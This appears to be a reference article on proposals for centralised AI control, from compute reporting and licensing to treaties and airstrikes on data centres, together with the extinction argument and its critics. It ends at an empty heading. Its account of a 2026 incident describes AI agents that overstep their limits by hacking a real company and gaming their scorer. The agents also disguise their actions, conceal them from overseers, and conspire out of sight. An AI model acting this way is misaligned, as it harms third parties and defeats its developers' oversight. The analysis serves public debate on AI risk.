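# Centralised control of AI and attacks on unlicensed data centres: the proposals, their justification and their critics

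## What is being proposed and the terms it uses

Centralised control of artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement that gives one authority, or a few, the power to decide who may build or run powerful AI systems. Proposals range from laws that would make companies tell a government what they are building to agreements under which states could bomb a data centre, an industrial building that houses the computers AI runs on. Supporters of the severe proposals fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect developers to build it before anyone knows how to prevent misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or humanity want, and they argue that a misaligned ASI could kill everyone.

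### From reporting duties to airstrikes

Reporting duties are the least demanding of the proposals. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and to disclose the location and size of their large computing clusters. A company that filed its reports could continue training. A few months later Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found no publicly known model trained with that much computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

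Under licensing, a developer has to wait for permission before going ahead. One version that Sastry and colleagues discuss would require a licence for access to large amounts of compute, the processing power that AI systems need. Critics of the idea told them that it protects incumbents and invites the industry to capture its regulator, which are the usual objections to licensing.

A compute cap is a limit on computing power that applies to everybody. Manufacturers could build it into the hardware by restricting how many chips an owner can link together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a cap in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. His cap would bind governments and militaries too, and would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient.

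The proposed bans differ in scope. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March and which is before the US Senate, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on AI's dangers. Six months later, Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw ASI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. Its definition of ASI includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the ban would apply earlier than its name suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), sets out a draft treaty that would impose a ban worldwide,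 potentially for decades.

A monopoly project would let AI development continue, but only in one place and under one management. It would restrict development less than a ban but require much more trust in whoever runs the project. Scher and colleagues reject it for now because, they argue, an international body would know no better than a company how to align an ASI. They accept that a globally monitored project might be one condition for ending the halt they propose.

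The most extreme proposals allow force against those who stay outside the controls. Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". According to MIRI's *Summary*, the MIRI treaty recognises a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing ASI when other methods have failed. Some strategists describe a similar threat without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the prospect of sabotage deters rivals from bidding for AI dominance.

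### Who may build, who decides, and what happens to those who disobey

Disputes about these proposals often conflate who may build advanced AI, who makes the decisions and how violations are handled. A licensing law lets many companies build, gives the decision to a regulator and leaves violators to the courts. In a monopoly project, the builder and the decider may be the same body, and people who fear concentrated power worry far more about that than about a licensing office. The MIRI treaty bans building ASI and gives the decisions to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Yudkowsky calls for a ceiling on computing power and for airstrikes on data centres that violate it, but he names no body that would judge whether the intelligence was good enough to act on. Someone can consistently want a strict licensing regime and oppose airstrikes, or favour deterrence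 by sabotage and distrust any central regulator.

The word "unlicensed" is similarly ambiguous. Under domestic law, an unlicensed operator is a company or person who trains or runs powerful AI without the required permission. Such an operator faces police and courts. Sanders and Casar would set prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for firms, and they compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For the rest of the world, their bill provides for agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. It does not authorise airstrikes, which a government would hardly need at home because it can send inspectors with a warrant or have the power cut off.

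Even within one country, the phrase "unlicensed data centre" is imprecise, because the organisation that breaks the rule may be only one of several tenants in a building it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This makes enforcement easier for a domestic regulator, which can order the owner to cut off one customer, but it complicates an attack, because destroying the building would also affect the other tenants.

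Under an international regime, the unlicensed operator may be a state that never consented to the rules. Treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them, but Scher and colleagues direct their nonproliferation measures mainly at states outside the agreement. They list these states, along with secret state-backed projects inside member countries, as the main ways the scheme could fail. The treaty requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but does not oblige them to enforce it themselves. The main proposals mention airstrikes only in this international setting. Calling the target "rogue" or "unlicensed" in this setting assumes that the regime has authority over it, which is part of what is in dispute.

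### Training, inference and the size of a run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using vast quantities of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

The difference between training and inference matters for control because training a leading model takes an enormous, concentrated effort, while a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen chips. Thieves can copy a finished model, and its developer may publish it as an open-weight model, whose numerical weights anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Proponents of strict control therefore want to act before training ends. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone, authorities would have to police inference as well, and far more intrusively.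 The two activities look much alike from outside. Most AI compute goes to inference, so a huge data centre may be serving chatbot users rather than carrying out a forbidden training run.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. When developers do not publish the total, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* relies on estimates that researchers derive partly from the hardware and how long it ran. The sum is simple:

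total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. That is more than nine times the 2023 reporting line. About half of the notable models in the data have no figure, including many of the newest, so larger runs may exist. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, one H100 would take about 75,000 years to train such a model, and 100,000 of them would take about nine months. OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6 Astra, some perhaps faster than the H100, according to an article on a Japanese games site (ずんこ。, 2026, *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*).

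The chips also have to exchange data constantly during training, so developers pack them into large clusters with very fast connections. Analysts compare clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the largest single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026.

### Why hardware is the favoured point of control

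Governments could in principle try to control any of the ingredients of AI: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. Sastry and colleagues argue for compute on four grounds, three of which are that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large clusters are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw enormous amounts of power. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speed is known. Algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, which illustrates how hard it is to control ideas.

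The remaining reason is that a few firms dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. MIRI also counts the specialised memory that sits beside the processor as a bottleneck. An authority that could supervise these few firms would know where nearly every new advanced chip went.

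Some links in the chain are more concentrated than others. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips above 90%. By the last quarter of 2025, on a broader count that includes Google's own chips, Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity shipped. These other chips weaken Nvidia as a choke point more than they weaken TSMC, which also makes chips for Google, AMD and Amazon. China's Huawei is the important exception, because the United States and its allies do not control its supply chain, but it is still small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

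Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold, so Scher and colleagues also want intelligence agencies and police to locate the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies own just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, and one estimate that Epoch cites puts the 2024 total of those above 100,000.

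The largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) locates them from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. The biggest it tracks by power, at New Carlisle in Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. The search becomes less reliable below about 100 megawatts. This is a problem because a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues calculate draws a little over 25 megawatts, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months by the arithmetic above. Intelligence services have better tools than a research group has, but they would be looking for something much smaller than New Carlisle, possibly underground or inside another industrial plant.

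Better algorithms make the target even smaller. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run that once needed 27,000 chips would need 1,000. They conclude that controls on hardware will not last unless governments also restrict research.

### The argument the proposals share

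Most advocates of strict central control rely on some version of the following argument. Many people who favour reporting duties or licences accept only part of it.

1. **The danger is catastrophic.** MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods; Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. See "The threat that proponents describe".
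2. **One builder anywhere suffices to cause it.** A misaligned ASI would not stay within the borders of the country that made it, so good behaviour by most developers protects nobody. This, too, belongs to "The threat that proponents describe".
3. **Voluntary restraint fails under competition.** Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause would buy around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably buy a couple of years. See "Proposals for a single AI project" and "Sabotage as deterrence between the United States and China".
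4. **Authorities can find and control the hardware.** The domestic version comes up in "Licences and bans in United States law", the international one in "A draft treaty that authorises force".
5. **Therefore control must be universal and, in the end, rest on force.** See "Yudkowsky's call to enforce a shutdown by airstrike" for the bluntest statement of this conclusion, and "Preventive strikes: the law and the nuclear record" and "Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026" for the evidence on what force achieves. "What the cases support" weighs the argument as a whole.

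The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises. Endorsing a strike requires two further claims: that destroying a facility would stop the programme instead of driving it into hiding, and that the attack would be less dangerous than the AI, even if the target belonged to a nuclear-armed state. Yudkowsky makes the second claim openly, asking governments to fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. How convincing that comparison is depends heavily on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

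## The threat that proponents describe

Advocates of central control fear different threats, and the control needed depends on the threat. Four recur in the debate: extinction caused by misaligned ASI, a rival state gaining a decisive advantage, misuse by small groups, and a seizure of power by whoever owns the AI. A measure that reduces one threat can make another worse.

### Four threats and the control each would justify

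Fear of extinction drives the most severe proposals. If nobody knows how to align an ASI, it makes no difference who builds it, so a rule that exempted one's own government would be useless. The natural remedy is a worldwide halt that also binds those who propose it.

Fear of a rival country supports different policies. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the worry that the first country whose AI could improve itself might gain a lasting advantage in global power. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. This fear justifies holding the rival back through export controls or the threat of sabotage (see "Sabotage as deterrence between the United States and China"). It gives no reason to stop development at home unless the rival stops too, and it can be a reason to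 speed up.

In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to do something harmful, such as make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The remedy is to control access by guarding models against theft, checking customers, and not releasing the most dangerous models as open weights. Destroying a data centre would do little to prevent misuse of a model that others had already copied.

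People could also use AI to seize power without the AI malfunctioning. A government or company with sufficiently capable AI might no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal to cooperate has limited rulers in the past. The remedy is to divide control of AI and subject every owner to outside inspection and legal limits. A monopoly project could make the danger worse (see "Proposals for a single AI project"). Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposed treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think it creates fewer than the present course does.

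Proponents also think humanity would probably survive everything on this list except misaligned ASI, which is why the case for force relies so heavily on the risk of extinction. They point out that people who worry only about the other dangers might still support a halt, because it would slow those down too. But these people would have less reason to accept airstrikes to enforce one.

### The extinction argument

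Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the argument at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they mean the title literally. According to the summary in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, life on Earth would end if the major AI companies succeeded.

The book starts from the point that developers grow AI through training rather than design it. Nobody can tell why a finished model does what it does by reading its numbers, which may run to trillions. Researchers can sometimes find a feature inside a model and switch it on, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but most of the machinery remains opaque, and few sceptics dispute this. The opacity is less damning than it sounds. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone understood how it worked, and they could do so because they could see what it did to patients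 and stop giving it.

Proponents next argue that developers cannot reliably set an AI's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and a system may behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes the problem as the difference between knowing what your creator wants and wanting it yourself. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved even much easier problems, such as preventing users from coaxing forbidden outputs from leading models, or preventing the models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying to users.

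This evidence shows that training is unreliable, but not that the result would be lethal. That would require a far more capable system to consistently pursue a goal incompatible with human survival. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's online statement of the argument, says an ASI would very likely be goal-oriented and have the wrong goals. Another of Alexander's readers suspects that most minds are not aligned to anything in particular, and that Yudkowsky expects a machine to be as single-minded as he is.

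Proponents also claim that nobody could stop a superhuman system. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, a conflict with an ASI "wouldn't even be close". Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go as a precedent, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Building a weapon or running a factory takes physical trial and error and other people's cooperation, and faster thinking speeds up only part of that work.

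Alexander's readers argued over the same point. Some observed that the cleverest people do not run the world. Others cited Cortés and Napoleon as counterexamples, and noted that an AI can run many copies of itself at once. A sceptic replied that two copies of a chess program will play to beat each other, so an AI's copies would not necessarily act together. That objection was reasonable in 2025, but in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams, although the company had meant to keep them apart.

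The last step in the argument is that developers get no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but AI developers can test their alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to launching a space probe that nobody can repair afterwards. If AI improves over many years, partial failures give people some practice. If AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up (see "A draft treaty that authorises force"), they may get little or none.

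Suppose that someone builds an ASI with present methods and that developers grow AI without understanding it. The book's thesis then depends on three more claims: that the ASI's goals turn out lethally wrong, that nobody can stop it, and that no earlier failure teaches people enough to prevent this. If each claim has probability *q*, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is *q*³. A reader who gives each claim 80% arrives at about 51%. To get below 10%, the reader has to put the typical claim below about 46%. To reach 99.5%, each claim needs about 99.8%, and the published evidence comes nowhere near supporting that. A sympathetic *Book Review* on GreaterWrong accordingly amends the title to "everyone (probably) dies", and this weaker claim is more than enough for the policy argument.

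### What experts estimate

Yudkowsky once gave a reporter the figure of 99.5%, according to The New York Times' *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025). Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026).

People outside MIRI also give high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) disclaims any precision. He uses the number to express his view that the basic disputes about AI's future are unresolved and will stay so until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has said he would tell governments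 10% within 20 years. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Yoshua Bengio, another founder, said 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10–25%.

Averaging these numbers would make little sense because they are for different outcomes. Hinton's 10% is for extinction within 20 years, while Amodei's range covers anything that goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that people survive. The estimates also come from people who chose to speak publicly about the danger, so they may not be representative.

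Surveys reduce that last problem. In the best known, now three years old, Katja Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% (2,778) answered. Scher and colleagues cite its finding that 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Other wordings raised that share to as much as 51%, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction varied from 5% to 10% depending on the wording. The answers show that concern was common among people who build AI well before the incidents of 2026, but they are not measurements, because they shift with the phrasing.

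Professional forecasters were less alarmed. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of predicting world events, gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. The median AI expert gave it 3%. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, though by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Low estimates of extinction risk that relied on slow progress now deserve less weight, although forecasters who misjudged the speed of progress did not necessarily misjudge the danger.

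### Why 10% might be enough

Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how societies treat other risks, so their case does not depend on the book's certainty. They write that regulators of nuclear power and other industries impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. By those ratios, a one-in-3,000 chance of 4,000 deaths is enough to justify expensive safeguards. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

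One weakness of the comparison is that nuclear engineers derive their probabilities from component tests and records of past failures, whereas the 10% is a summary of opinion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because they are based on neither comparable past events nor an accepted theory. Proponents can reply that this uncertainty does not justify assuming the risk is small.

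The other weakness matters more for the use of force. Safeguards at a power station do not themselves risk a nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, *r* the chance that remains under it, and *w* the chance that enforcing it causes a catastrophe of similar size. On this measure alone, the halt is worth having if

*p* − *r* > *w*

If secret projects survived and the halt cut the risk only from 10% to 6%, enforcement could add at most four percentage points of risk before it did more harm than good. A treaty that nearly every power accepted might easily stay within that limit. A strike on a nuclear-armed state that had never joined might add more risk than it removed, particularly if it only delayed the programme. So a reader can accept the 10% argument for a halt and still reject airstrikes.

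### The incidents of 2026

Proponents now cite existing models as well as theory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) begins its account of the year's dangers with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability it compares to a nation state's. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain at finding them was unclear. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), OpenAI said in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking capabilities, the most dangerous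 rating in its own framework.

These capabilities are most relevant to misuse. They also lend some support to the claim that a hostile ASI would be hard to stop, since it would need to break into computers, among other things, but they don't show whether a model would try to do so.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is more relevant to that question. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when about 1,200 of them, which were meant to work in isolation, began to cooperate over an unauthorised message board. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the warnings OpenAI missed: a team noticed message-board activity in late May, and further signs followed in June and early July. The break-in came on 11 July, and OpenAI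 took another week to work out what was happening. An unreleased model, which OpenAI has since shut off, ran 95% of the agents.

OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, for six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attacking agents already had a way to get the answers to their test. They broke in to learn how OpenAI would score them, so that they could fool the scorer. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing to help the group, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents disguised what they were doing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that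 the agents often recognised that hacking a real company was outside their assignment but carried on. A handful considered telling OpenAI, but none did.

The incident strongly supports the claim that developers cannot reliably set goals. OpenAI did not want this behaviour, and the agents knew it. The incident is much weaker evidence of lethal goals. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test. One refused to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", so it had evidently acquired some of the values its developers intended, although it went on using its stolen access. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom establish what control is or what is being lost. Here OpenAI lost track of its agents for some weeks but could still turn the model off.

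The investigation was limited because the researchers could not run the unreleased model and had too much material to read. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they relied on AI agents to analyse the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. They do not believe that this agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much deeper access in such cases, including permission to run the models involved and to interview staff.

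Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means the distance from that cheating to a takeover, not the probability of one. She expects that within another six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take charge of its research, while governments and armies came to depend on the same systems. Each stage after the hidden operation is conjecture. But the July agents could have hidden better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scoring program, and she doubts that the next warning will be as visible.

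OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI relates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A leading company had so little confidence in its containment that it paused twice in two months, which also shows that a company can stop when it chooses. The pauses are weak evidence about extinction, since a careful firm would do the same after an ordinary security failure. They are stronger evidence about competition, because Jackson and Ford criticise Anthropic, which had spoken in favour of pausing, for not responding to the August announcement.

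Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that all this is reason enough for governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful but normal general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they describe the thesis as a very weak claim that societies should deal with AI as they deal with other such technologies.

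They expect transformation to take decades, because researchers must first invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and people and organisations must then adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not bring an equally sudden increase in power over the world. They reject scenarios of explosive self-improvement and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They foresee AI far more advanced than today's, with a growing share of human work devoted to controlling it.

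If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the proposals for central control are themselves dangerous. They argue that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable ASI would make things much worse, because such measures would increase inequality and the other familiar harms of new technologies. They also consider nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI out of most hands, infeasible. They call it brittle in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* because it depends on a single choke point. If one copy of a dangerous model leaks, a society that relied on containing it has no other defence.

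Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, or making society harder to harm, no matter who has AI. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out the four kinds they propose: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume humans stay in control. This is persuasive against hackers or terrorists, since defenders can repair software and hospitals can prepare for outbreaks, but it would be of little use against an ASI that could outwit every defender. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise, but they doubt that such an ASI is coming. They also blame governments for the appeal of extraordinary measures, because resilience requires competent everyday policymaking, which the US federal government is bad at.

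The summer's incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their theory. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. Narayanan had earlier told a World Bank audience that preparation for catastrophic risks was "on track".

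They still hold to their main point, that known methods of control (security measures that work even when an agent misbehaves) would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI failed to use them. They advise spending more on control than on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also see support for their belief that AI's dangers emerge gradually, because rogue agents became notorious when they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That is true of this episode, but partly by luck. One of the warnings in July came from an outage on the message board, after OpenAI had overlooked earlier ones.

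Other critics address the book directly. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls many failed prophecies, including Yudkowsky's warning that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Kraus (2025) states his verdict in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The company Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in rapid AI progress, calls the book's case unfalsifiable in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees a story that suits the industry, in which ASI is inevitable and only its makers can keep people safe from it. This may explain why some executives talk as they do, but it fits MIRI poorly, since MIRI wants to shut down their projects.

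### What proponents answer

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes six of the original essay's theses, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits govern its progress and that control is enough without alignment. The dispute over control has become the most practical. Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to rely on stronger containment while agents improve every few months and keep the same motives. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. Nobody has tested either view on systems much more capable than the people guarding them.

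Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien answer mainly by tracing a year in which AI agents went from writing software to breaking out of their test environments and hacking companies. They stress that OpenAI was late to disclose this and at first did so incompletely. These events only partly answer the charge of unfalsifiability. The book's account of training predicts that models will acquire aims nobody chose, and models have acquired such aims, but milder theories, including Kapoor and Narayanan's revised one, predict that too. The book's distinctive claim is that such aims become lethal and unstoppable once the system is strong enough. That claim is untested, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody should test it.

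People can reach much of the proponents' conclusion without sharing their certainty. Scott Alexander recalls, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, that MIRI told him its advantage over other groups was "moral clarity", whereas most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Some of those who are uncertain now want a pause too. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who long argued against Yudkowsky that AI would advance fairly smoothly, said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano wants to pause until alignment and security are much better. Those terms leave open how governments would treat a country that refused.

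The two camps also agree on some near-term steps. Cotra wants rules enforced "uniformly and fairly" on every company, and Kapoor and Narayanan want legal liability and binding standards for how AI companies run themselves. An ordinary legislature could enact both without settling whether ASI would kill everyone.

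## Licences and bans in United States law

No federal law requires American companies to get permission before they train or release an AI model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but they may decline. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a Senate bill that would make such access compulsory for the first time. Other proposals would let officials block a release, stop a training run or send offenders to prison.

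### How a licence would work

To get a licence, a maker has to show that its product is safe enough, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. US nuclear regulators have traditionally issued one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI licence could likewise cover training, release or both.

A licensing law first needs a test of who has to apply for a licence. A test based on compute can be applied before training starts, because the developer already knows how many chips it will use and for how long. Anthropic proposed such a test in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would exceed this compute threshold in about a month.

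A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1), and later developers could build its equal without applying for a licence. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, so such a threshold suits a licence to release a model better than a licence to train one.

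A company above the threshold would file an application with its training plan, its safeguards and its protections against theft. After training, the regulator or an outside laboratory would test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, break into computers or escape its operator's control. The regulator might attach conditions to its approval, such as keeping logs, checking customers and reporting incidents. Inspectors would check that the company met these conditions, and the regulator could revoke the licence if it did not. Revocation works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it has no effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

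Penalties have to be large enough that a company cannot treat them as a cost of doing business. For firms as rich as the leading AI developers, that means enormous fines or personal liability for executives.

### From Altman's testimony to the letter from AI workers

The best-known early call for licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short legislative framework. It proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models on condition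 that they tested the models, managed their risks and reported incidents.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once they release it, and that models spread quickly. They therefore wanted safety standards, a register of developers and some means of enforcing the standards. Licensing was the strictest means they considered, but they warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

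Congress did not enact any of this. An earlier bill, whose sponsors included Senators Angus King and Maggie Hassan, would have created an *Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful systems. The fine for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Altman had changed his mind by then, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

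Opinion inside the companies shifted again in the summer of 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for licensing. In September Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

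### Three proposals of 2026

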